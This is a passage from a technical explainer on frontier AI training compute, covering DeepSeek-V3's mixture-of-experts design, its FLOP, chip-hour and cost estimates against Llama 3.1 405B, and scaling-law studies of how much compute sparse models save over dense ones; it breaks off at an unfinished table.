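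Later in 2025 Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* concluded that there had been "a pause, not a halt", partly because of the supply of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a run of 1e27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, and that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of that year but needed many of them to serve customers. He did not expect a new run of that size before 2027.

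The forecasts that followed from this view also use different measures. In December 2024 Erdil gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. In September 2025 Epoch AI's analysts predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. That increase could come from reinforcement learning, without any more pretraining compute.

The versions of the no-growth claim differ enough that evidence against one often leaves another standing:

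| Version | Measure | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models became about ten times smaller (Erdil, December 2024) | Total parameters, inferred from price and speed | A reliable count near GPT-4's 1.8 trillion for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Every model OpenAI released for two years was smaller (Chow and Gross-Whitaker, 2025) | Size of OpenAI's releases from March 2023 to February 2025 | One release in that period with more parameters than GPT-4 |
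| Frontier models other than Grok 3 used compute similar to GPT-4's or less (Erdil, early 2025) | Training FLOP of released frontier models | A frontier model released before Grok 3 that took several times GPT-4's FLOP |
| Most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's compute (Epoch AI, September 2025) | Training FLOP of the best-performing models | Estimates above about 6e25 FLOP for most of the best models of 2023 to 2025 |
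| Spending on training stayed fairly flat (Erdil, early 2025) | Dollars spent on training runs | Accounts or disclosures showing that the typical frontier run cost several times as much as GPT-4's before Grok 3 |

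## How much compute and money did DeepSeek-V3 take compared with dense frontier models?

Llama 3.1 405B has far fewer parameters than GPT-4 reportedly does, but it probably took more computation to train. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, two-thirds more than Llama 3.1 405B, but its pretraining took less than a tenth of the chip time. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023, released the model's weights and a detailed technical report in December 2024. Anyone can therefore count the parameters, and the report gives enough training figures to check them for consistency.

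### 256 small experts per layer

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 61 layers that represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers. The first three layers have ordinary feed-forward networks. Each of the other 58 has 256 small experts, from which the router picks eight for each token, and one shared expert that processes every token.

An expert consists of three tables of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers, or about 44 million weights. The parameter counts follow from that:

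experts the router chooses among = 58 layers × 256 × 44 million ≈ 654 billion

everything else (attention, shared experts, embeddings) = 671 − 654 ≈ 17 billion

active = 17 billion + 654 billion × 8/256 ≈ 37 billion

V3 uses 5.5% of its weights for each token, about a third of the share in the leaked GPT-4 design. Each expert in the leaked design has nearly a billion weights per layer, about 20 times as many as one of V3's. V3's router picks eight experts out of 256, which allows about 400 trillion combinations, compared with 120 for the leaked design's two out of 16. V3 can therefore match a token to a much more specific combination of weights.

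DeepSeek relied much less than the Switch Transformer team on a loss penalty to spread tokens evenly across experts, because too large a penalty makes the model worse. Instead, V3's router adds a small adjustment to each expert's score before picking the top eight. After every training step, the software lowers the adjustment for experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few. The adjustment affects only which experts the router picks, and the original scores still determine how much each expert's output counts. DeepSeek kept a very small penalty as a safeguard and reports dropping no tokens.

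V3 also uses an unusual form of attention, which DeepSeek calls multi-head latent attention. While generating text, a language model normally keeps two lists of numbers in memory for every earlier token, so that attention can refer back to them. V3 compresses the two into one short list and expands it when needed. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, put the memory at 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. The memory saving mostly helps when the model is serving users, and the method requires extra arithmetic.

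During pretraining, DeepSeek attached an extra layer that predicts the token after next. The model works without this layer, so the count of 671 billion parameters excludes it. The total of 685 billion that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2024) gives in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* probably includes it.

### Between 3e24 and 6e24 FLOP

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives

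6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP

which is about 15% of the FLOP reported for GPT-4, even though V3 processed slightly more tokens. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, an analysis of the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, does the same multiplication and rounds the result to 3e24.

Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, count 250 billion operations per token on passages of 4,096 tokens, the longest that DeepSeek used in the main part of pretraining. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, that is 3.7e24 FLOP, 13% more than the formula gives. The difference is probably the computation for attention across a passage, which the formula omits and which is unusually heavy in V3. Epoch AI calculates that when V3 generates text, this computation equals the computation done with the weights at a length of about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for Llama 3 70B. For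 Llama 3.1 405B, Zhao and colleagues count 2,448 billion operations per token, less than 1% above the formula. But they give 394 billion for Alibaba's dense Qwen 72B, where the formula gives 432 billion, so they may not have counted every model in the same way.

Estimates of 5e24 to 6e24 operations also circulated on online forums. They came from multiplying 2.8 million chip-hours by a peak speed of 1.4e15 operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 40%. The first two inputs are reasonable, but 40% is too high. Dividing 3.3e24 by the chips' peak output over the pretraining run gives a utilisation of about 24%, which accounts for the whole gap. The parameter and token counts are a better basis for an estimate because they don't require assuming a utilisation rate.

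V3 is heavily overtrained by the standards of dense models. It processed 400 tokens for each active parameter, ten times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. A model with the same design but more active parameters and less text could probably have reached the same loss with fewer than 3.3e24 FLOP.

### What 8-bit numbers change

A FLOP count does not reflect numerical precision, which falls when each number is stored in fewer bits. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 16-bit numbers, while DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit ones. An 8-bit multiplication and a 16-bit one each count as one operation, but a chip such as the H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit multiplications per second.

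8-bit numbers are very coarse. DeepSeek's format uses one bit for the sign, four for the magnitude and three for the digits, which leaves only eight values between one power of two and the next. The range is also narrow, so if a developer rescales a whole table to fit its largest entry, one outlier can make the other entries inaccurate. DeepSeek therefore rescaled the numbers in small groups, 128 at a time for the data passing through the network. It also found that the chip kept only about 14 bits when adding up 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test, so it moved the running sums to 32-bit storage after every 128 products.

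DeepSeek tested the method on two smaller MoE models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, and the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training. DeepSeek still used higher precision for attention, the router, the embeddings and the output layer. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* points out that the speed-up is therefore less than twofold.

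Precision also affects utilisation figures, because a chip's peak speed depends on it. Epoch AI put V3's utilisation at 23%, assuming that DeepSeek used the version of the H800 that plugs into a standard server slot and peaks at 1.5e15 8-bit operations per second. The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* assumes the faster version, which has nearly the same specification as the H100. That seems more likely, since DeepSeek describes the kind of links between chips that normally come with the faster version. Its 8-bit peak is about 2e15, which would make the utilisation 17%. Measured against the same chip's 16-bit peak, V3's run reached 35%, which is an ordinary figure. Assuming a typical 16-bit run on the faster chip would have given a more accurate estimate of V3's FLOP than the forum writers got by allowing for 8-bit training.

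Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write in the SemiAnalysis article *DeepSeek Debates* that leading American developers had been training with 8-bit numbers "for some time". If so, a hardware-based compute estimate for a closed model that assumes 16-bit arithmetic could be too low by up to a factor of two. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* uses the hardware's peak 16-bit speed unless a developer has said it trained in 8-bit.

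### Chip-hours against Llama 3.1 405B

DeepSeek reports that pretraining V3 took 2.664 million H800 hours, or 54 days on its 2,048 chips. Willison gives 30.84 million H100 hours for Llama 3.1 405B. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market in response to American export controls. Patel and colleagues say it has the same computing power as the H100 but slower connections to other chips, so an hour on either chip provides the same amount of arithmetic.

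| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama ÷ V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion | 0.6 |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Training FLOP | 3.3e24 | 3.8e25 | 11.5 |
| Chip-hours | 2.66 million | 30.84 million | 11.6 |
| FLOP per chip-second | 3.4e14 | 3.4e14 | 1.0 |

The last row shows the FLOP each chip performed per second, which is training FLOP divided by the product of chip-hours and 3,600. DeepSeek's chips did no more work per second than Meta's, so the gap in chip time comes almost entirely from the gap in FLOP. Llama took more FLOP because it had 10.9 times as many active parameters and trained on 1.05 times as many tokens. When V3 came out, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that it had needed about 11 times less "compute" than Llama, meaning chip-hours. The same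 ratio holds for FLOP, but only because the two companies' chips ran at about the same speed.

The match is less exact than the table suggests. DeepSeek's 2.664 million hours equals its rate of 180,000 hours per trillion tokens multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens, so the company probably calculated the total from a running speed rather than logging it. Llama's hours seem to include lost time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a running speed of 400 trillion operations per second per chip, at which Llama's pretraining would have taken 26.3 million hours, about ten times V3's. Zhao and colleagues' higher operation count for V3 raises its speed to 390 trillion operations per second per chip. These adjustments change the comparison by 10% to 20% and leave the explanation unchanged.

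DeepSeek's chips did most of their work in a format that doubles their peak speed, yet they were no faster than Meta's because of the time V3 spent moving data. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips, so most tokens had to travel to other chips and back at every MoE layer. Epoch AI estimated how long this would take over the network that connects DeepSeek's servers. Sending 7,168 16-bit numbers to each of eight experts, in each of 58 layers, for each of 14.8 trillion tokens comes to about 1e20 bytes. At 50 gigabytes per second for each of the 2,048 chips, the outward trip in the forward pass would take more than 11 days. With the return trip and the backward pass, communication alone could have taken longer than the whole run did.

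DeepSeek reduced the communication overhead by sending each token to at most four servers, because the links inside a server are about three times faster than the network between servers. It also ran communication at the same time as arithmetic, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for it. Even so, V3's chips did less arithmetic per second than they would have in a plain 16-bit dense run. At Meta's measured speed for such a run, 3.3e24 FLOP would have taken about 2.3 million chip-hours instead of 2.66 million.

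The 8-bit arithmetic therefore helped keep V3's chip-hours low by offsetting what the MoE design lost to communication. It can have doubled the speed at most, so without it V3 might have needed as many as 5.3 million chip-hours, which would have made the gap with Llama about sixfold. The actual gap without it would lie between sixfold and 11.6-fold, because some of the arithmetic used higher precision anyway and some of the time went on communication.

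### Scores

Despite the eleven-fold saving, V3 outscored Llama 3.1 405B on several tests. DeepSeek compared the two models before the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. V3 scored 64.4 against 52.8 on MMLU-Pro (hard multiple-choice questions across many subjects), 61.6 against 49.0 on the MATH set of competition problems, and 65.2 against 54.9 on HumanEval (short programming tasks). Llama did better on some tests of English reading and common sense, including a school reading-comprehension exam (56.8 against 51.3).

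Llama was also slightly better at predicting text on a standard held-out collection, at 0.542 bits per byte against V3's 0.548 (lower is better). This is the result closest to the loss that scaling laws predict, and V3 came within about 1% of Llama, which used 11.5 times as many FLOP.

The finished assistants compare as follows. DeepSeek ran all the tests itself, and the figures are percentages:

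| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 75.9 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 78.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 51.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2 | 73.8 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| AIME 2024 (a harder mathematics contest) | 39.2 | 23.3 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 42.0 | 24.5 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
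| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 17.1 | 38.2 | 28.4 |

V3 scores higher than Llama on every row and higher than GPT-4o on all but factual recall. It beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet only in mathematics, and that lead is weak evidence about pretraining because DeepSeek used its R1 reasoning models to generate training examples for the final stage of V3's training.

People who tried the model were a little less impressed than the table would suggest. Interconnects called V3 "very capable" but found its later training shallow, although V3 ranked in the top ten on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. Dario Amodei, whose company sells Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Sonnet remained much better at real-world coding. Sonnet also scored higher than V3 on SWE-bench in DeepSeek's own tests.

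Epoch AI compares V3 with another Meta model, Llama 3 70B, which took about twice V3's FLOP and scores well below it. V3 also roughly matched or beat a second dense model that took more than ten times its FLOP. The MoE design can't fully explain either result, because DeepSeek also used different data and a different form of attention.

### What the $5.576 million paid for

Soon after V3's release, headlines reported that DeepSeek had trained a frontier model for under $6 million. The figure comes from DeepSeek's own table of chip-hours, at an assumed rent of $2 per H800 hour:

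| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer passages | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training as an assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The second row shows how much compute attention can take on long passages. After the main run, DeepSeek briefly trained V3 on about 126 billion tokens, in passages of 32,000 tokens and then 128,000. This stage used less than 1% of the text but 4% of the hours, and took roughly five times as many hours per token as the main run. The usual formula would miss most of this extra compute.

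The price of $2 per GPU-hour is an assumption, and The Next Platform did not know whether it was the going rate in China. At that price, Llama 3.1 405B's GPU-hours would cost about $62 million, close to the leaked $63 million figure for GPT-4, which assumed $1 per hour for an older chip.

DeepSeek also said that the total excluded earlier research and "ablation experiments", which are test runs that add or remove one feature at a time to measure its effect. In some of these, described in the report, DeepSeek tested the load-balancing method and the extra prediction layer by training two pairs of models with 229 billion total and 21 billion active parameters, each model on more than half a trillion tokens. By the formula, those four runs took about 2.8e23 FLOP, or 9% of V3's pretraining compute. Interconnects guessed, from common practice at other laboratories, that all the pretraining experiments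 took two to four times the compute DeepSeek reported, which would cost $11 million to $22 million at the same rent.

Patel and colleagues called the $6 million headline "wrong" as a measure of V3's cost. They estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, with another $944 million to operate them. They believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, in several versions.

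Those figures may well be right, but they cover hardware that lasts for years and that the two companies also used for financial trading, research and serving customers. If the estimate of 50,000 chips is accurate, V3's official run took less than 1% of what they could do in a year. The estimate is also hard to check, because SemiAnalysis published neither its sources nor its full model. Other writers repeated the 50,000, including Amodei, who credited SemiAnalysis for the mix of chips, so their agreement adds no independent support. As the article usefully points out, DeepSeek's $5.6 million for one run should not be compared with the billions that American companies spend in total.

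Amodei agreed on this point and compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he wrote had cost "a few $10M's" to train nine to twelve months before his essay. He assumed that the cost of reaching a given quality falls about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should have cost three to four times less by the time he wrote. He also judged V3 to be worse than the American models by a margin equivalent to about a factor of two in training cost, which would make a saving of up to eightfold normal. He therefore called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve".

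An eightfold saving that brought the cost down to $5.6 million implies a starting cost of about $45 million. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost less than that, as "a few $10M's" easily allows, V3 was cheaper than Sonnet by no more than the trend predicts, which is why Amodei called it on trend "at best". But his argument depends on two numbers that he estimated himself. The fourfold rate was a guess. He linked to another estimate without giving its value, and the one published figure he stated, from a 2020 paper by his own team, was 1.68-fold a year for improvements in algorithms alone. At that slower rate, the expected saving would be roughly threefold, and V3 would probably have beaten the trend. The factor of two for quality is his judgement of a competitor's model, in an essay where he argued for tighter export controls on China. He declined to give Sonnet's exact cost, so nobody outside Anthropic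 can check the comparison.

The choice of baseline matters even more. V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B, and a fourfold annual trend would predict a 1.8-fold saving over that period, but the actual saving was elevenfold. V3 was a large jump from Meta's published model but, by Amodei's account, not from Anthropic's. Both can be true if American companies with closed models were already using similar methods, as the GPT-4 leak and the SemiAnalysis remark about 8-bit training suggest. Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek's software was about six months behind that of the leading American laboratories.

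Amodei also noted that outsiders can verify V3's size but not its token count. They can't verify its chip-hours either. Epoch AI found no sign that DeepSeek had understated the cost and, if anything, thought the run had used surprisingly many chip-hours for its FLOP count.

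## At equal training compute, how much better is a sparse model than a dense one?

To measure how much training FLOP sparsity saves by itself, researchers train dense and MoE models on the same text with the same recipe. DeepSeek-V3's advantage over Llama 3.1 405B doesn't measure this saving, because the two models differed in more than sparsity. Controlled comparisons usually take too much compute to run with large models, so researchers train a hundred or more small ones and fit a scaling law, an equation that gives the loss for any model size, amount of text and number of experts.

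Nearly all scaling laws published since 2022 favour MoE models, but their estimates of the FLOP saving range from about threefold to more than fortyfold. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each study held fixed.

### Why the advantage seemed to fade

The least favourable result came from DeepMind. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models: dense models of six sizes, and MoE versions of each with 2 to 512 experts. The MoE versions sent each token to one expert, so they did almost the same arithmetic per token as the dense model they came from. The team tried three ways of choosing the expert: a learned router that spreads tokens evenly, a router trained by reinforcement learning, and a fixed rule based on the token's ID number. The learned router worked best, but one form of equation fitted all three:

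log(loss) = a · log N + b · log Ê + c · log N · log Ê + d

Here *N* is the number of active parameters and *Ê* is the number of experts, adjusted so that the gains level off when there are very many experts. The product of the two logarithms lets the benefit of extra experts depend on model size. Adding experts lowered the loss at every model size the team tried, but by less as the models grew. Later papers took this to mean that MoE models are more efficient than dense ones only up to a certain size.

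Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens, regardless of size. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024), Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues argued that this choice made the MoE advantage fade, because a model that grows while its training text stays the same ends up undertrained. They ran more than 100 experiments on 16 billion to 130 billion tokens, increasing the amount of text with the compute budget. In their fitted equations, each doubling of the text shrinks the part of the loss caused by too little text by about 10% for an MoE model and about 8% for a dense one. They concluded that MoE models beat dense ones at every compute budget and that the gap widens with scale.

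Tian and colleagues give the same explanation. With the same training compute, the best MoE model needs more text than the best dense one, so when both train on the same text, the MoE model is more likely to get too little.

The joint law of Ludziejewski and colleagues, fitted to more than 280 models, helps to reconcile these findings:

loss = a · Ê^δ · N^(α + γ ln Ê) + b · Ê^ω · D^(β + ζ ln Ê) + c

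*D* is the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss due to the model's limited size and the second is the loss due to limited text. The constant *c*, about 1.36, is what would remain with unlimited size and text. *Ê* appears in the exponents because the number of experts changes how quickly each term shrinks. For a dense model and for one with 32 experts per layer, the fitted values are:

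| | Dense model | MoE model, 32 experts per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from limited size | 30.4 · N^−0.182 | 16.5 · N^−0.156 |
| Loss from limited text | 54.0 · D^−0.197 | 235 · D^−0.265 |

Limited text hurts the MoE model more than the dense model below about 2 billion tokens, and less above that. The MoE model's advantage in the size term, however, shrinks as active parameters increase and disappears at around 14 billion.

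If the training text stays at 130 billion tokens, as in the DeepMind experiments, the fitted equation predicts that the MoE model's loss is lower than the dense model's by 0.135 at 1 billion active parameters, 0.093 at 10 billion and 0.073 at 100 billion. The advantage shrinks as the models grow, as Clark and colleagues also found.

When each model gets the best split between size and training text, the sparse model's saving in FLOP grows with the budget. At 1e20 FLOP, the 32-expert model's loss is 0.117 lower than the dense model's, and a dense model would need 2.9 times the FLOP to match it. At 1e22 FLOP, the gap in loss is only 0.088, but closing it would take 3.5 times the FLOP. Loss falls more slowly as budgets grow, so even a smaller gap can take proportionally more computation to close. Whether the MoE advantage fades therefore depends partly on whether we measure it in loss or in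 FLOP.

Ludziejewski and colleagues' predicted optimal sizes show how the best split changes with the number of experts. Each cell gives active parameters, then training tokens:

| Experts per layer | 1e20 FLOP | 1e21 FLOP | 1e22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 1.7 billion, 9.7 billion | 5.7 billion, 29.3 billion | 18.8 billion, 88.6 billion |
| 8 | 0.99 billion, 17 billion | 3.8 billion, 44.3 billion | 14.4 billion, 115.8 billion |
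| 32 | 0.67 billion, 24.9 billion | 2.85 billion, 58.4 billion | 12.2 billion, 136.9 billion |

At 1e20 FLOP, the best 32-expert model has about 60% fewer active parameters than the best dense model, but at 1e22 it has only 35% fewer. The same figures suggest that 130 billion tokens is about right for a dense model with 28 billion parameters or a 32-expert model with 11 billion active parameters. If both models had 20 billion active parameters, 130 billion tokens would be too many for the dense model and too few for the 32-expert model.

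### Limits on total size

Abnar and colleagues at Apple varied the share of experts that stay idle for each token. At a fixed FLOP budget, the loss fell steadily as that share rose, and it fell at about the same rate at every budget they tried.

At equal training compute, increasing sparsity keeps lowering the loss only if there is no limit on the model's total parameters. When Abnar and colleagues fixed both total parameters and training compute, the loss fell with sparsity up to a point and then rose again. At a fixed total size, a sparser model uses fewer weights on each token, and eventually it does too little computation per token. The best sparsity was higher for models with more total parameters and lower for models trained with more compute.

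Ludziejewski and colleagues worked out what this means for actual hardware. They assumed that a model's weights, stored as 16-bit numbers, had to fit in memory along with the working data for 16,000 tokens of text. Their table gives the number of experts per layer that leads to the lowest loss, with 1 meaning a dense model:

| Training budget | 24 GB (a gaming card) | 80 GB (one H100) | 640 GB (a server with eight H100s) |
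|---|---|---|---|
| 1e21 FLOP | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 1e22 FLOP | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 1e23 FLOP | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 1e24 FLOP | 1 | 1 | 16 |

A larger compute budget calls for more active parameters, which take up memory that could otherwise hold idle experts. At 1e22 FLOP, the best 32-expert model has 265 billion total parameters and needs 530 GB, which fits on the server but not on a single H100. The limit on total size matters less for frontier laboratories, which can spread a model over several servers, than for someone who wants to run a model on one chip.

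An MoE model can beat a dense one even when both use the same amount of memory. The team trained models with 1.1 billion total parameters on the same FLOP budget, one dense and the others with two or four experts per layer. The MoE models had fewer active parameters, so they could train on more text within the budget, and they reached a lower loss over part of the range of budgets. As a rule of thumb, the team suggests that an MoE model with E experts, for E up to eight, will beat a compute-optimal dense model of the same total size if it trains on E times as many tokens. The rule applies only when there is enough text to train on, and the team limited it to eight experts because its equation becomes unreliable for heavily overtrained models.

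### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

Scaling laws predict loss, which doesn't fully determine how well a model does on particular tasks. Abnar and colleagues compared models of different sparsity that had the same pretraining loss. The models did about equally well on language understanding, common-sense reasoning and world knowledge, but the sparser ones did worse on reading comprehension. Abnar and colleagues suspect the reason is that sparser models do less arithmetic per token, but they say this needs more analysis. In a separate test, writing out reasoning before answering helped MoE models more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. This fits their explanation, because writing more tokens means doing more arithmetic per question.

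Later results on reading are mixed. Llama 3.1 405B beat DeepSeek-V3 on a school reading-comprehension exam, as the Apple result would suggest. Tian and colleagues found the reverse with smaller models trained on identical text. Their MoE model averaged 71.6 on two versions of a similar exam, against 69.2 for a dense model with seven times as many active parameters. But it scored 35.7 on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, against the dense model's 48.0. If sparser models are weaker on some tasks at the same loss, a FLOP saving calculated from loss overstates the developer's gain on those tasks.

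### Efficiency leverage

The most direct answer to the question is a measure that Tian and colleagues call efficiency leverage:

efficiency leverage = FLOP a dense model needs ÷ FLOP an MoE model needs, at the same loss

A leverage of 2 means that the MoE model needs half as much computation as a dense one. A dense model has a leverage of 1 by definition, and an MoE design worse than a dense one has a leverage below 1.

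To measure leverage, the team first found good training settings for MoE and dense models at different budgets. It then changed one feature of the MoE design at a time, in runs of up to 3e20 FLOP by its own count (about 1e21 by the usual formula). Most of these runs used over three times the compute-optimal amount of text, to imitate the overtraining common in practice.

The activation ratio mattered most. This is the share of experts that process a token, including any experts that every token passes through. The team kept the arithmetic per token constant and added experts until only 0.8% of them were active. At every compute budget, the loss was lowest at 0.8%. Leverage also grew with the budget, which contradicts the earlier finding that the advantage of sparse models fades with scale.

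Tian and colleagues found that, with the total expert weights fixed, splitting them into more and smaller experts first lowered the loss and then raised it. The loss was lowest when each expert's internal width was between a quarter and a sixth of the length of a token's vector. The best size was larger when the router spread tokens unevenly. Krajewski and colleagues had found that smaller experts always helped, but the smallest they tested were a quarter of the vector's length, the upper end of Tian and colleagues' best range. DeepSeek-V3's experts are slightly above that range, at two-sevenths.

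Other choices made little difference. One shared expert was usually enough, and making the first few layers dense cost almost nothing. Tian and colleagues therefore left both out of their law:

leverage = Â^(α + β log G + γ (log G)²), with α = 1.23 − 0.076 · log C

*C* is the FLOP budget, and *Â* is the activation ratio plus about 1.6 percentage points. *G* is the granularity, which is twice the length of a token's vector divided by an expert's width, so a larger *G* means smaller experts. The fitted values are β = −0.117 and γ = 0.0167.

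Suppose that 3.1% of experts are active, *G* is 12 and the budget is 1e22. Taking the logarithm of *C* in base 10 and that of *G* in base 2, which reproduces the team's published prediction, the exponent is

−0.444 − 0.419 + 0.215 ≈ −0.649

and 0.047 raised to that power gives a leverage of 7.2. Halving the activation ratio would increase it to 9.4, and doubling the ratio would cut it to 5.2. The returns diminish because of the 1.6 points added to the ratio. Even with an unlimited pool of idle experts, the formula gives a leverage of no more than about 14.5 at this budget and granularity.

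To test the prediction, the team trained an MoE model, Ling-mini-beta, with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. Both trained on the same trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this took about 5e21 FLOP for the MoE model and 3.7e22 for the dense one. The dense model learned faster at first, but the MoE model caught up, and the two improved almost in step on standard tests. At the end, the MoE model averaged 45.5 across these tests and the dense model 44.0.

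The "over 7×" result is the ratio of the two models' active parameters, since both trained on the same number of tokens. It accurately measures leverage only if they also reached the same loss. The paper's introduction reports a lower final loss for the MoE model, but a later section says that it nearly matched the dense model, with a gap of about 0.01. On the loss curve that Ludziejewski and colleagues fitted for dense models, a gap of 0.01 at this scale corresponds to roughly 15% of the training FLOP. If the MoE model did end with the higher loss, its leverage was a little over 6.

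Both models were also heavily overtrained. According to the team's own formulas for allocating compute, the dense run's FLOP would have been best spent training a model of about 30 billion parameters on about 200 billion tokens. The test therefore measures the leverage between two models that take little compute to run, not between the best dense model and the best MoE model for a given training budget.

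A leverage of 6 or 7 is far more than the saving of about 3.5 times implied by Ludziejewski and colleagues' equation for 1e22 FLOP. Most of the difference probably comes from the design of the experts. Ludziejewski and colleagues used full-sized experts, at most 32 per layer, and sent each token to just one of them. They expected smaller experts to increase the saving. DeepSeekMoE, an earlier model with small experts, used 2.8 billion active parameters to match a dense model with 7 billion, a similarly calculated saving of about 2.5 times. But it had only 16 billion total parameters and was much less sparse than Ling-mini-beta.

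Krajewski and colleagues estimated that an MoE model trained with 1e20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with twenty times as much compute. Tian and colleagues usually measured a saving of less than tenfold. They point out that the earlier study used a sparser design and gave every model the same training settings, although the best settings change with the budget. If those settings suited the MoE models better than the dense ones, they would have inflated the saving. The lower estimate is more credible because Tian and colleagues tuned the settings for each budget and then checked their prediction with a larger pair of models.

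### Counting chip time instead of FLOP

These studies all measure compute in FLOP, but developers pay for chips by the hour, and chips often do fewer useful operations per hour when training a sparser model. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026), from Amazon, studies this trade-off by fitting a scaling law to about 150 MoE training runs, with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters. Its main equation resembles the one Abnar and colleagues used, with an extra term for expert size.

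With compute measured in FLOP alone, loss kept falling as sparsity increased, up to the sparsest models in the data, which used only about 2% of their parameters on each token. The best sparsity was always at the edge of the tested range, so the law could not identify an optimum within it. Sarkar and colleagues' equation includes penalties for sparsity that would eventually outweigh the gains, but only beyond that range.

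They then estimated how fast each design would run on a cluster of B200s, Nvidia chips two generations newer than the A100. Sparse models run more slowly partly because chips handle many small multiplications less efficiently than a few large ones. Moving tokens between chips also takes time, as it did in DeepSeek-V3's run. And a model with more total parameters leaves less memory free, which limits how a developer can divide the work between chips. On 512 chips, the design with the lowest loss per FLOP took 1.70 times as long for each operation as the least sparse design. Splitting the experts more finely slowed training by up to 2.66 times.

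The alternative is to fix the cluster and the number of days instead of the FLOP. For each design, Sarkar and colleagues calculated how many useful operations the cluster could complete in that time, then used their scaling law to estimate the loss. With 256 chips for 20 days, the model with the lowest estimated loss had 96 experts per layer, with two active for each token. It had 14.5 billion active parameters, 4.4% of the total, and its training run would complete 1.23e23 FLOP at 12.4% utilisation. A less sparse model with 32 experts per layer would complete 1.94e23 FLOP, 58% more, but end with a higher loss.

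Across clusters of 128 to 1,024 chips and training times of 10 to 40 days, the best share of active parameters stayed between about 3.7% and 8.5%, with no clear trend. DeepSeek-V3's 5.5% is in that range, while the 15% in the leaked GPT-4 design is well above it. The best model grew mostly by adding active parameters, from 14 or 15 billion on the smaller clusters to 58 billion on the largest.

The team tested its method on real hardware by training four of the recommended designs. Their measured speeds ranked in the predicted order but differed less than predicted. One model had very small experts, with 126 billion total parameters and 5.6 billion active, and another had larger experts, with 250 billion total and 8.5 billion active. At equal training compute, the model with small experts had the lower loss until about 1e22 FLOP, after which the two were nearly equal. At equal chip time, the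 larger model overtook it much earlier, because its chips completed about 1.2 times as many useful operations per hour.

This supports the argument that a FLOP count can favour the wrong design, but it is weaker evidence about which active share is best. The model that did better on chip time was the sparser one, using 3.4% of its weights per token against 4.4%. The runs therefore show the drawbacks of very small experts more clearly than those of sparsity. None of them used an active share as low as 2%, so they can't show that such a model would have done worse.

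The best sparsity also depends on the software. The recommended model's 12.4% utilisation is far below the 30% to 50% typical of large training runs. DeepSeek reached 35% of its chips' 16-bit peak with a model of similar sparsity, helped by 8-bit arithmetic and carefully designed communication. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that they modelled fairly basic training software. With faster software, a sparser design might be best.

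A leverage measured in FLOP therefore probably overstates the saving in chip time. A model with a leverage of 7 that ran 1.7 times slower per operation than its dense rival would cut chip-hours only about fourfold. Sarkar and colleagues measured that slowdown against a less sparse MoE model, so it could be larger against a dense one.

### From small experiments to frontier runs

The experiments behind these scaling laws used from about 1e18 to about 1e21 FLOP, and the largest tests of their predictions used between 1e22 and 4e22. GPT-4 took about 2e25 by most estimates. Applying any of these laws to a frontier model of that size means extrapolating to 500 times the compute of the largest test, and to at least 20,000 times that of most of the runs used to fit the law.

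How much this matters becomes clear when one extends the published equations. The table gives the FLOP saving over a dense model at three budgets, after converting Tian and colleagues' count to the usual formula:

| Law and MoE design | Largest runs in the fit | 1e20 FLOP | 1e22 FLOP | 1e25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
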